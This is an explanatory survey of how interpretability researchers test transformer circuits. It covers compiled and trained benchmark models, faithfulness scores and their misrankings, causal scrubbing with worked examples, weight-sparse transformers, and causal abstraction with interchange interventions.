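*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One program calculates, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". In the compiled model, an MLP first marks each token as 1 if it is an "x" and 0 otherwise. An attention head then averages the marks up to the current position. For the input x, a, c, x, the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

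Even here, Miller and colleagues found that the correct circuit depends on the ablation. The attention head receives position information directly from the input, and this information is the same for every input of a given length. Resampling replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection seems unnecessary. Zero ablation removes it, and the model fails. Conmy and colleagues had scored three discovery algorithms against the zero-ablation circuit, although the algorithms relied on resampling, and none fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues scored them against the resampling circuit and ran them all on connections, all three recovered it perfectly.

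Compiled models differ from trained ones in that most of their weights are zero. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers, each to follow a chosen circuit while keeping more realistic weights. In 85 of them, the circuit came from a compiled program, and the other implements a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. During training, Gupta and colleagues swapped activations between inputs in both the program and the transformer, and penalised the transformer when the two outputs differed. An earlier method used only this penalty, so components outside the circuit could contribute to the answer. To prevent this, Gupta and colleagues also swapped the activations of those components and penalised any change in the answer.

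They then tested five discovery methods on 16 of the models. ACDC clearly beat a method that learns which nodes to keep, which earlier comparisons on a few tasks had not found. EAP-IG did about as well as ACDC, while plain EAP did poorly. This may be partly because EAP relies on gradients, and training left the models with very small ones. The models are also tiny and perform one task each. Under zero ablation, some components outside the intended circuits did affect the output, so either the circuits are not entirely accurate or zero ablation is unreliable.

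*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares discovery methods instead of individual circuits. Its circuit track covers the indirect-object task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, three newer language models with up to 8 billion parameters, and one InterpBench-style model with a known circuit. Each method must supply circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. Mueller and colleagues plot normalised faithfulness against circuit size and take two measures from the curve. A larger area under the curve indicates better performance. The area between the curve and 1 measures how far the circuits' performance is from the full model's, whether above or below, so 0 is best.

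EAP-IG did best overall. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, it had a distance of 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. Patching each edge exactly gave 0.02 there but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, where EAP-IG again had 0.03. Exact patching can do worse than an approximation partly because it tests one edge at a time, and removing many edges together can have a different effect. Mueller and colleagues also ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow. Methods that used altered prompts for their ablations did better than those that used means, as expected, since the benchmark's evaluation also uses altered prompts.

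A second track tests whether methods can locate a specific variable, such as the carried digit in an addition. In the original results, features from sparse autoencoders (networks trained to break activations into simpler parts) were no better at this than individual neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports significant gains on this track from later entries.

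### When the higher score goes to the worse circuit

Benchmarks and discovery algorithms both rely on the assumption that the more faithful of two circuits is the better one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026) by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size, so that neither had an advantage from including more of the model.

Each circuit received two scores. F measured faithfulness on 100 validation prompts as the negative KL divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the model's, so a higher F means a closer match. Q was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model on 100 held-out prompts. For Greater-Than, Q instead counted answers that were valid later years. A pair of circuits, B and W, is misranked if B has the higher Q but W has the higher F.

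The experiments covered ten tasks from InterpBench and four in pretrained models: indirect objects, Greater-Than, docstrings and acronyms. To study the score separately from any search algorithm, Geng and colleagues first made variants of the known or published circuits by swapping some components. They kept the variants and their Q values fixed and changed only the ablation used to compute F. On Greater-Than, the share of misranked pairs of variants rose from 4.4% under resampling to 53.4% under zero ablation. In the pairs misranked under zero ablation, the circuit with the higher faithfulness had a Q about 25.5 percentage points lower on average.

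No ablation method was the worst in every case. In comparisons of the published indirect-object circuit with its variants, mean ablation misranked 33.9% of pairs and zero ablation misranked 3.9%.

The problem also affected circuits from real discovery algorithms. On the four pretrained-model tasks, with resampling, the share of misranked pairs was:

| Discovery method | Misranked pairs | Average loss in Q when misranked |
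|---|---|---|
| Edge-SP (learns which edges to keep) | 13.2% | 1.96 points |
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 points |

Scoring by logit difference or probability difference gave similar overall rates. The losses are small, however. One point is a single prompt in 100, and Geng and colleagues set no minimum gap for counting a pair, so some of these pairs are probably near-ties that another sample of prompts would reverse. Larger failures did occur under resampling, where 333 of 2,879 misranked pairs among the variants on the pretrained-model tasks involved a loss of at least five points.

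Geng and colleagues measured Q under resampling ablation, so it is also limited to showing how a circuit behaves in an altered model. The jump to 53.4% on Greater-Than partly reflects a disagreement between zero ablation and resampling, and someone who trusted zero ablation could draw the opposite conclusion from it. The known circuits in InterpBench support Q as a measure, since they matched their models on at least 97% of held-out answers. The published docstring circuit matched its model on only 34%. Geng and colleagues accept, however, that a circuit could match every answer without being the actual mechanism.

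They attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. When researchers ablate everything outside a circuit, the components inside it receive unusual inputs and may compute something different than in the intact model. One circuit may then rank above another because the replacement activations disrupt it less. Even an activation from a real prompt can be disruptive when inserted into a run on a different prompt.

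To test this, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs from the discovery experiments that were misranked on both sets of prompts, with a gap in Q of at least half a point. They left the circuits unchanged but restored the intact model's signals on some of the excluded connections. They searched for helpful restorations on the validation prompts, with up to 50 attempts per pair, and then checked them on the held-out prompts. In 96 of the 100 cases, some restoration reversed the ranking on both sets. In 60 cases, restoring only about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough.

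The same restoration worked on new prompts, which is good evidence that context distortion contributes to these errors. The 96% doesn't show how much of all misranking has this cause, because the search allowed so many attempts on selected cases. Restored signals can also carry information that a circuit could not have computed alone, so Geng and colleagues offer restoration as a diagnosis, not a replacement for the faithfulness score.

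## Causal scrubbing

The result of causal scrubbing, unlike the indirect-object circuit's 87%, can depend on the jobs that researchers assign to the heads. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues developed the method at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organisation, and presented it in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (2022). Researchers swap activations that should be interchangeable if a description is right. For example, if a head only signals whether a name is a repeat, its output on one sentence with a repeated name should work just as well in another sentence with a repeated name. Researchers make every such swap at once and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

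### The hypothesis as two graphs and a map

Chan and colleagues start with a dataset D and a function f, and try to explain the average of f over D. Usually f is the model's loss, a measure of error that falls as the model gives the right answer a higher probability. Each item in D therefore includes the correct label, and the loss calculation counts as part of the network.

A hypothesis is a triple, h = (G, I, c):

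- G is a graph of the network's computation. Researchers may rearrange the calculation, for instance by splitting a sum into its terms, as long as G gives the same output as f on every input.
- I is the interpretation graph. Its nodes compute things that people can understand, such as "is the first number greater than 3?"
- c is a map that pairs each node of I with a different node of G. If two nodes are connected in I, their partners must be connected in G.

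Any node of G without a partner is unimportant for the behaviour, according to the hypothesis. The map c only pairs up nodes and doesn't specify which activation stands for "yes". Causal scrubbing therefore tests whether inputs with the same value at a node of I are interchangeable at its partner in G, which is a weaker claim than a full translation.

In Chan and colleagues' toy example, a network receives three numbers and must answer whether the first or second is greater than 3. Components A, B and C read the input and pass their outputs to D, which gives the answer. The hypothesis is that A checks the first number, B checks the second, D answers yes if either check succeeds, and C and the third number don't matter.

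### The two permitted replacements

Consider the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4). The right answer to both is yes, but for different reasons.

| Component | Supposed job | On (5, 6, 7) | On (8, 0, 4) | May researchers swap the activations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Is the first number greater than 3? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Is the second number greater than 3? | Yes | No | No |
| C | Nothing relevant | – | – | Yes |
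| D | Did either check succeed? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The swaps at A and D replace an activation with one that supposedly means the same thing. The swap at C is the other permitted kind, which replaces an unimportant activation with one from any input. Researchers can also make this kind of swap on only some of the values that enter a component. If A uses only the first number, they can change the second and third numbers that enter A without affecting the answer.

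Researchers give every route through the network its own copy of the input so that they can change a number on its way into A but not on its way into B. Chan and colleagues call this "treeifying" the network, because the graph becomes a tree.

### The algorithm

The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes as many replacements as the hypothesis permits:

1. Pick a random item from D as the reference. Its label will determine the loss.
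2. Look at each component that feeds the current node, starting with the output node.
3. If the component has a partner in I, randomly choose an input that agrees with the reference on the partner's value. This input becomes the reference for everything upstream of that component.
4. If the component has no partner, use its activation on a random input. All the unimportant components that feed the same node share one random input.
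5. Continue back to the inputs, then compute forwards from the chosen pieces and record the loss.
6. Repeat for many references and average the results.

Suppose the first reference is (5, 6, 7). One possible set of draws is:

| Component | What the draw must match | Draw |
|---|---|---|
| D | The answer is yes, as for (5, 6, 7) | (8, 0, 4) |
| A | The first number is greater than 3, as in (8, 0, 4) | (9, 2, 1) |
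| B | The second number is not greater than 3, as in (8, 0, 4) | (2, 3, 8) |
| C | Nothing | (0, 9, 5) |

A then keeps the 9 but takes its second and third numbers from yet another input, and B keeps only the 3. Only the label of (5, 6, 7) remains. If the hypothesis is right, A still signals yes, B signals no, and D correctly outputs yes.

Chan and colleagues prove that this is the most random way to choose the inputs (the one with maximum entropy) that still gives every node of I the combinations of incoming values it would have on real data. Scoring a circuit by resampling ablation is a special case of causal scrubbing in which the interpretation graph is just the circuit, with no account of what its parts compute, and all the replacements are of the unimportant kind.

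To score a hypothesis, Chan and colleagues calculate the share of the loss recovered:

(L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

L_model is the loss of the intact network, L_scrubbed is the loss after the replacements, and L_random is the loss after shuffling the labels across inputs. A hypothesis scores 100% if scrubbing leaves the average loss unchanged and 0% if scrubbing raises it to L_random. Scores can also be negative or exceed 100%, and Chan and colleagues treat them as an aid for comparing hypotheses, not as a literal fraction of the behaviour explained.

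### Why resample

Chan and colleagues take the claim that a component is unimportant to mean that it carries no relevant information about the current input. The network may still rely on the component's usual range of values. Researchers who call a component unimportant rarely mean that any value would work there, since a huge one would break almost any network. Resampling tests the claim because it keeps the usual values but breaks their link to the input.

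Replacing activations with zeros or means also changes their range of values, which can make a component look more or less useful than it is. For example, a network's numerical predictions might rise when an irrelevant component is fixed at its mean. This ablation would improve predictions on data where they are usually too low, but worsen them where they are usually too high, making the component seem important.

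Replacing a component's output with a fixed value can also make an important component look unimportant. In another example from Chan and colleagues, a network normally uses modules M1 and M2, but has learned to use M3 instead when M2 outputs zero. Zero ablation of M2 activates M3, which makes M2 appear to do nothing. Resampling gives M2 a normal but wrong output, so M3 stays off and performance drops.

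### A bracket checker

Chan and colleagues first tried causal scrubbing on a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The model classified 99.99% of randomly generated strings correctly. Based on earlier work, they believed that it keeps a running total from right to left, adding 1 for each closing bracket and subtracting 1 for each opening one. For a balanced string, this total must end at zero (the count check) and never fall below zero (the depth check). They suspected that two heads output the result of the count check and a third outputs the result of the depth check.

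To test this, they drew a separate input for each of the three heads. The inputs for the two count heads had to agree with the reference on the count check, and the input for the third had to agree on the depth check. Everything else that fed the output came from a random string. They then made the hypothesis more accurate or more specific:

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
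| Two heads report the count check and one reports the depth check | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The count heads also check that the first bracket is an opening one | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| As above, plus how the count heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| As in the second row, plus how the depth head gets its information | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| All of the above | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

With an intact loss of 0.0003 and a shuffled loss of 4.30, the first score is (4.30 − 0.52) / (4.30 − 0.0003), or 88%.

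Scores fall as claims become more specific because each new claim permits more swaps, and small errors add up. The depth head is especially sensitive. Testing how it gets its information requires drawing a separate input for every position in the string, up to 40 in all, and one false alarm is enough to make the head classify the string as unbalanced. This hypothesis recovered 77% at first, and 84% after Chan and colleagues adjusted their definition of the depth check to match the slightly uneven attention of an earlier head.

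The percentages make the hypotheses look better than they are. Shuffling the labels of a very confident network produces an enormous loss, so even a poor hypothesis can recover much of it. About 26% of the strings were balanced, and assigning every string a 26% chance of being balanced would give a loss of about 0.57. That is less than half the loss of the most detailed hypothesis, which supposedly recovers 72% of the loss. Its accuracy of 82% does beat the 74% from always answering "unbalanced", so the hypothesis captures something, but the scrubbed network is often confidently wrong. Chan and colleagues chose the shuffled baseline because they wanted to explain why the network makes the guesses it makes, including the confident ones.

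A control also shows that some claims contribute little to a score. The third row includes the claim that the count heads rely on a particular first-layer head. Before adding a claim about how that head encodes its information, Chan and colleagues replaced the head's output with its output on a random string, and the score fell only from 88% to 84%.

### Induction heads

The second test used a language model with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs. If a text mentions "Dursley" and later reaches "Durs", an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "ley", the token that followed "urs" earlier. In the standard account, a head in the first layer marks each token with the one before it. The induction head compares the current token with these marks and copies the token whose mark matches.

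Chan and colleagues chose web text that ended in tokens for which induction tends to help. The loss was 0.160 with the model intact and 0.213 with the outputs of its two induction heads resampled. They measured how much of this 0.053 gap each hypothesis recovered. They scrubbed the induction heads' queries, keys and values separately and then together. The values are the content a head copies from the positions it attends to.

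| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also corrects for heads that attend to earlier copies of the same token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

So the standard account was missing most of the information that determines where these heads attend. The last revision came from looking at attention patterns, which showed that three first-layer heads often attend to every copy of the current token in the text. Copies of the same token carry the same information at that stage, so these heads behave almost as if they attended only to the current token, and the final hypothesis treats them that way. A further refinement for punctuation and a few common words raised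 the total to 89%.

Chan and colleagues made each revision to address the shortcomings of the last, so the 86% measures how well they fitted this behaviour, and the score could be lower on a new kind of text. Except for the refinement that reached 89%, these tests examined only which routes carry the information, not what the nodes compute. Unlike the bracket tests, they therefore replaced only what was hypothesised to be unimportant.

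### The indirect-object circuit

Alexandre Variengien, who co-wrote the indirect-object study, later applied causal scrubbing to its circuit while working at Redwood Research. He replaced the activations on every route outside the circuit with those from a sentence that had the same template but different names. In the first test, which let every MLP carry information along the circuit's routes, as in the original study, the scrubbed model kept 50% of the original logit difference. In a stricter test, where the circuit's heads could pass information to each other only directly and not through MLPs, the model kept 22%.

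The results varied widely from prompt to prompt, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points. But with 100 prompts, the uncertainty in each average is only about 6 points, so both averages are clearly below the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported. Variengien didn't know the cause of the spread but suspected that different names trigger different internal structures.

Variengien gave two reasons for the gap between 87% and 50%. First, resampling activations is more destructive than replacing them with means, as Wang and colleagues did. An activation from another sentence can promote the wrong name, while a mean over many sentences favours no particular name. Second, causal scrubbing controls the connections between heads as well as the heads themselves. In the original test, the name movers could read the induction heads' correct output directly. The circuit has no such connection,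 so causal scrubbing blocks it.

The second reason is less certain, because Miller and colleagues found that ablating single connections instead of whole heads raised this circuit's score. Their tests differed from Variengien's in other ways, so the two results don't directly conflict. The drop from 50% to 22% is easier to explain, since it came from restricting the MLPs, whose role the original study left open.

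Variengien concluded that the explanation was worse than the faithfulness score had suggested, but not bad enough to cast strong doubt on the study's claims. The circuit was probably still one of the best small sets of routes for describing the behaviour, although many other routes mattered too. Like the induction tests, these two tests check only which routes matter. Testing whether the heads carry out the three-step algorithm would require swaps between sentences that agree on a particular step.

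### How false hypotheses can pass

A low score counts against a hypothesis, but a high score can't prove one. The simplest problem is that errors can cancel out. Suppose a network should add up a list of digits followed by a final number that is either +1 or −1, each half the time. The network does this but always adds 2 too much, so its error is always 2. A researcher wrongly claims that it ignores the final number, and scrubbing therefore replaces that number at random:

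| Real final number | Replacement | How often | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 25% | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 25% | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 25% | 2 |

The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis scores 100%. Checking each input separately would expose the mistake, and so would comparing the scrubbed network's answers with the intact network's. Chan and colleagues preferred the average loss because the stricter comparison requires an explanation for every random quirk of the network, even quirks that don't affect its performance.

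They describe a similar case inside a network. An induction head adds 10 to a logit, an inhibiting head subtracts 3, and other parts add 3. A hypothesis that includes only the induction head gets the right total of 10 but misses two mechanisms. They don't expect such exact cancellation to be common, though it could arise if researchers keep adding helpful components until the score looks right.

Scrubbing can even supply information that the network lacks. In another example, a network must guess a bit it cannot compute, and each question is labelled easy or hard. A right guess earns 2 points on an easy question and 10 on a hard one, while a wrong guess loses 1 or 20. To maximize its score, the network guesses on easy questions and outputs "I don't know", for 0 points, on hard ones. It averages 0.25 points per question.

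Suppose someone claims that the network gives the right answer to hard questions. For a hard question whose answer is 1, scrubbing may then substitute any input on which the network supposedly outputs 1. Half of these are easy questions on which it happens to guess 1. The scrubbed network therefore answers half the hard questions correctly and gets none wrong, which raises its average to about 2.6. Under this false hypothesis, the replacements are chosen using the correct answers, so they pass those answers to the network.

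Drawing inputs separately can also hide errors. Chan and colleagues split the depth head's input at each position into four terms and drew each from a different string. The score rose from 77% to 84%, even though the hypothesis had become more specific, because a misleading signal in one term was now diluted by the others. The researchers didn't consider the improvement legitimate, since a hypothesis that permits separate draws should also hold when the terms are drawn together.

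### Hypotheses with the same input-output map

Causal scrubbing doesn't test how a node computes its output. A hypothesis with a single node, "the network outputs whether the string is balanced", recovers 100% of the bracket checker's loss but doesn't explain how the network checks the string. Similarly, for positive numbers, comparing 1/x with 1/y gives the same answers as comparing x with y directly. If the interpretation graph represents the whole comparison as one node, both descriptions get the same score.

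Dividing the node into steps can distinguish such descriptions. Two methods of sorting a list produce the same result but different intermediate values, and a hypothesis that specifies the wrong intermediate values permits swaps that should damage the output. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how specific the hypothesis was. Chan and colleagues prefer more specific explanations but have no measure of specificity. In the online appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, they add that because researchers can rearrange a network's calculation, they can even replace it with a lookup table of the network's outputs. The method is meant to check whether an interpretation is faithful, not to ensure that it is mechanistic.

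### What the dataset allows

Causal scrubbing can only use activations from inputs in the dataset. If two features always occur together there, hypotheses based on either one permit the same swaps and get the same score. The bracket experiments came close to this case. The first hypothesis left out the check on the first bracket but still scored 88%, and Chan and colleagues say that nobody could have told from this score alone that something was missing.

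The toy case shows how new data can expose a mistake. Suppose A really does check whether the first number is greater than 3, and compare that description with two false ones. The dataset starts with two inputs and grows by one at a time:

| Dataset | "A checks for more than 3" (true) | "A checks for more than 4" | "A does not matter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) | Loss unchanged | Loss unchanged | Loss unchanged |
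| Add (2, 1, 9) | Loss unchanged | Loss unchanged | Loss rises |
| Add (4, 1, 6) | Loss unchanged | Loss rises | Loss rises |

In the first dataset, A outputs yes on both inputs, so treating its output as irrelevant causes no errors. A outputs no on the added input (2, 1, 9). If A's activation on that input replaces its activation on (8, 0, 4), neither check succeeds and the network wrongly outputs no. The data still can't distinguish a threshold of 3 from a threshold of 4, because every first number so far is either above both or below both. Only (4, 1, 6) distinguishes them. The false threshold of 4 groups this input with (2, 1, 9), and swapping A's activations between the two makes the network output no when it should output yes.

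A larger dataset is a harder test only if the new data separate features that previously varied together, or vary features that were previously constant. A million more inputs like (5, 6, 7) would leave all three descriptions tied. Variengien's replacement sentences, for example, all came from the same template, so the test could not show whether the circuit relied on something the template kept fixed.

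Broader data can also change what researchers have to explain. When Chan and colleagues tested their explanation of the bracket checker, they left out the difficult strings in its training data, partly because the network did worse on them and its low loss there would have been harder to explain. Their scores therefore apply only to the random strings.

Causal scrubbing is also limited by the computation it requires. Each important component may need its own input, and each input requires at least a partial run of the network. If a signal can pass through or skip each of n layers, it has 2ⁿ possible routes, which is 8 for three layers and 4,096 for 12. Most hypotheses treat many routes as one, which reduces the computation but makes the hypothesis less specific. Researchers also have to turn an informal idea into exact graphs, which took Chan and colleagues some work even for the bracket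 checker.

### Adding an adversary

Chan and colleagues suggest testing a hypothesis against an adversary who tries to change its score by adding details. The adversary proposes a second hypothesis, and researchers combine the two, allowing a swap only if both hypotheses permit it. If the combined hypothesis gets a very different score, the original left out something important.

This exposes several of the false hypotheses above. In the induction example, the adversary adds the inhibiting head, and the total falls from 10 to 7. In the guessing game, the adversary adds that the difficulty label matters, so hard questions can replace only other hard questions and the extra points disappear. For the bracket checker, the adversary requires all four terms to come from the same string, which returns the score to 77%.

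The remedy doesn't catch every cancellation. In the addition example, restricting which inputs may replace one another never changes the average error. Within any group of interchangeable inputs, replacing +1 with −1 is as likely as the reverse, so the gains and losses still balance. A stronger adversary could choose the replacements instead of drawing them at random. Always inserting +1 would raise the average error from 2 to 3 and show that the final number matters.

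Combining hypotheses is also an unsolved problem. Researchers may rearrange a network's calculation before testing a hypothesis about it, and two hypotheses can depend on incompatible rearrangements. Chan and colleagues considered this a serious gap because the freedom to rearrange seemed very important in practice. They hoped for a procedure they could trust even with explanations found by automated search, but did not have one.

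### Weight-sparse transformers

Causal scrubbing remains a reference point for strict testing, and the theory of causal abstraction now treats it as one of several related methods. But researchers often use weaker tests, even in work that aims for unusually rigorous circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which should make its role easier to trace.

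They extracted circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. An algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss when every other node was fixed at its mean over the training data. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with the same overall loss. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Ablating the circuits while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

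Gao and colleagues also used one circuit to correctly predict how the full model would behave on new inputs. The model decides how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text so far. They predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the full model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. These results are evidence about what the circuit computes, which the ablation scores don't provide.

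By the standards of causal scrubbing, however, Gao and colleagues say that their circuits are not fully faithful. The circuits fall short on both kinds of replacement:

- Activations with the same supposed meaning should be interchangeable. To test this, Gao and colleagues forced each node to take one of only two values. This worked for some tasks but not others. Some nodes carry information in the strength of their activation, such as whether a list is nested once or twice.
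- Unimportant nodes should be replaceable with any value they take on the training data. In early experiments, this was much harder to achieve than good performance under mean ablation.

Gao and colleagues argue that mean ablation is still a reasonable substitute. Unusual activations should harm a circuit far more often than they help it, so the test is more likely to underrate a circuit than to overrate it. They also found that mean ablation gave more complete circuits than patching between paired prompts, which misses the parts that handle whatever the two prompts share, such as a variable name. This argument applies to narrow pairs, not to resampling from the whole training set. Gao and colleagues accept that full confidence in the circuits would require some version of causal scrubbing.

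A replication gives reason to doubt that unusual activations rarely help. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. Drori then ran the search on an absurd task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes with an accuracy above 95%, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she". It had apparently assembled a new behaviour from the model's parts by choosing which to ablate.

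Drori also found nodes that played different roles in the circuit and in the full model. One node tracked the gender of the first name in a sentence in the circuit, but not in the full model. In another circuit, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the sentence, whereas the same head in the full model attended strongly to the name.

The discrepancy was larger on new prompts. Drori extracted circuits using sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the pronoun to the first name or by choosing the gender opposite to the second name's. Of 100 searches with different random starting points, 77 reached the target loss. On new sentences where both names had the same gender, many of these 77 circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability,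 while the full model gave it 81% on average. The failing circuits had learned to choose the gender opposite to the second name's, a strategy the full model could not have been using.

These results show that a search can exploit the ablation it is scored on. They don't show that the circuits from OpenAI are wrong, because Drori used different tasks and mostly ablated with zeros, which gave smaller circuits but, as Drori acknowledges, may have made them less faithful. Drori considers causal scrubbing a promising basis for a better test, though possibly too strict. A less demanding option is to have an adversary choose which of the supposedly unimportant nodes to ablate, so that a circuit can't depend on one convenient combination.

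## Causal abstraction and proofs

Causal scrubbing swaps activations that should mean the same thing under a hypothesis, so the output should stay the same if the hypothesis is correct. Researchers can also swap in an activation that should mean something different and use the hypothesis to predict how the output will change. This is the central test in causal abstraction, the theory of when a simple algorithm is a correct higher-level description of a network.

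*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models, in which each variable is a function of other variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a value inside the network and translating the outcome into the algorithm's terms gives the same result as making the corresponding change in the algorithm.

### Interchange interventions

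The Stanford AI Lab illustrates the test with a small network that correctly adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get a subtotal, which a neuron called L3 holds, and then adds the third. Researchers test this with an interchange intervention:

1. Run the algorithm on a base input, [1, 3, 5]. The subtotal is 4 and the answer is 9.
2. Run it on a source input, [4, 5, 6]. The subtotal is 9 and the answer is 15.
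3. Return to the base input but set the subtotal to 9. The algorithm now gives 9 + 5 = 14.
4. Make the same swap in the network, by saving L3's activation on [4, 5, 6] and inserting it into the run on [1, 3, 5].

If the network outputs 14, this is evidence that L3 holds the subtotal. If it still outputs 9, L3 had no effect on the answer. An output of 12 would be ambiguous, because L3 might hold either the sum of the last two numbers (1 + 11 = 12) or only the first number (4 + 3 + 5 = 12). Researchers therefore need to try many pairs of inputs.

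The test can distinguish between algorithms that always give the same answers. A network can get the correct sum by adding either the first two numbers or the last two first, so checking its sums can't show which order it uses.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree:

IIA = P[ N(b; h ← h(s)) = A(b; v ← v(s)) ]

Here N is the network, A is the algorithm, and b and s are the base and source inputs. The activation h is supposed to hold the algorithm's variable v, and the arrow means "replace with". If b and s are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the formula only measures how often the network gives the algorithm's answer. A network can match the algorithm's answer on every input and still have a low IIA if it solves the task in a different way.

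Geiger and colleagues work through a comparison task in which the input is two pairs of shapes and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm checks the left pair, checks the right pair, then compares the two results. For the base input (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square), the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the answer is "false". If researchers replace the activation for the right pair with the corresponding activation from an input that ends in two triangles, the answer should become "true".

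With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs. That gives 81² = 6,561 base-source pairs for each of the two intermediate variables, and 81³ = 531,441 combinations when both variables get new values from separate sources. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to follow the algorithm and confirmed that every swap has the predicted effect. Researchers studying a language model can only sample from the possible swaps, so the score depends on which inputs they draw from.

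Researchers can also train a network to pass this test, and Gupta and colleagues used a stricter version of that training to make the InterpBench models.

### Variables spread over several neurons

A trained network rarely keeps one variable in one neuron. Suppose two neurons hold a + b and a − b, and a researcher wants to replace only a with its value from another input. On a base input with a = 1 and b = 2, the neurons output 3 and −1. On a source input with a = 5 and b = 0, they both output 5. Copying either neuron's source value into the base run would change both a and b. The researcher must instead recover a (half the neurons' sum) and b (half their difference) from the base run, replace a with 5, and convert back. The neurons then hold 7 and 3, a combination that occurred in neither run.

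The conversion is called an alignment map. In distributed alignment search (DAS), researchers pick a layer and decide how many dimensions each variable may occupy. They train a rotation of the layer's activations until swaps in the rotated space give the outputs the algorithm predicts, then measure IIA on held-out swaps.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network trained on the comparison task. Researchers could not match the algorithm's variables to groups of neurons, but they could after a rotation. Training the map creates a risk, however, because the search adjusts the map until the hypothesis succeeds.

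### The difference from causal scrubbing

In the addition example, causal scrubbing could replace L3's activation on [1, 3, 5] with its activation on [2, 2, 9], because the subtotal is 4 in both cases. The answer should still be 9. Geiger and colleagues point out that scrubbing uses the algorithm only to decide which inputs may replace one another, and never intervenes on it. An interchange intervention also intervenes on the algorithm, so the algorithm's output can provide a prediction for a new answer, such as 14.

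Scrubbing also randomises the parts of the network that are unimportant under the hypothesis, while an interchange intervention leaves them as they were in the base run. Scrubbing usually compares average losses, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. IIA avoids this by scoring each swap separately.

Neither test is always stricter than the other. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-alonso and Zverev, 2023) compares these two methods and a third, and shows that each accepts some hypotheses that at least one of the others rejects.

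### Fitting any algorithm to any network

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the alignment map to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be as complex as researchers like. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable. This holds for text, since there are only countably many finite strings.
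2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would lead the network to give it.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps that use values from real inputs, which are the ones researchers normally test.

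The addition example shows how the proof works. Since no two inputs share an activation, each activation contains everything about its input. The map can encode the entire input in each output coordinate, so researchers can read any variable, including the subtotal, from any coordinate. Suppose they then swap one coordinate, taking the subtotal from [4, 5, 6] and everything else from [1, 3, 5]. No real input produces this combination, so the map can convert it back into any unused activation, including one that makes the network output 14. The network then passes the test only because the map was built to produce the right answer.

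The conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second condition almost always holds for transformers with random initial weights, if the weights and activations are exact real numbers. Other networks can violate it, but no two of 1.28 million random inputs produced identical activations in a small network they trained. The third condition can fail in language models that cannot output certain tokens, though earlier work found that this is rare in practice.

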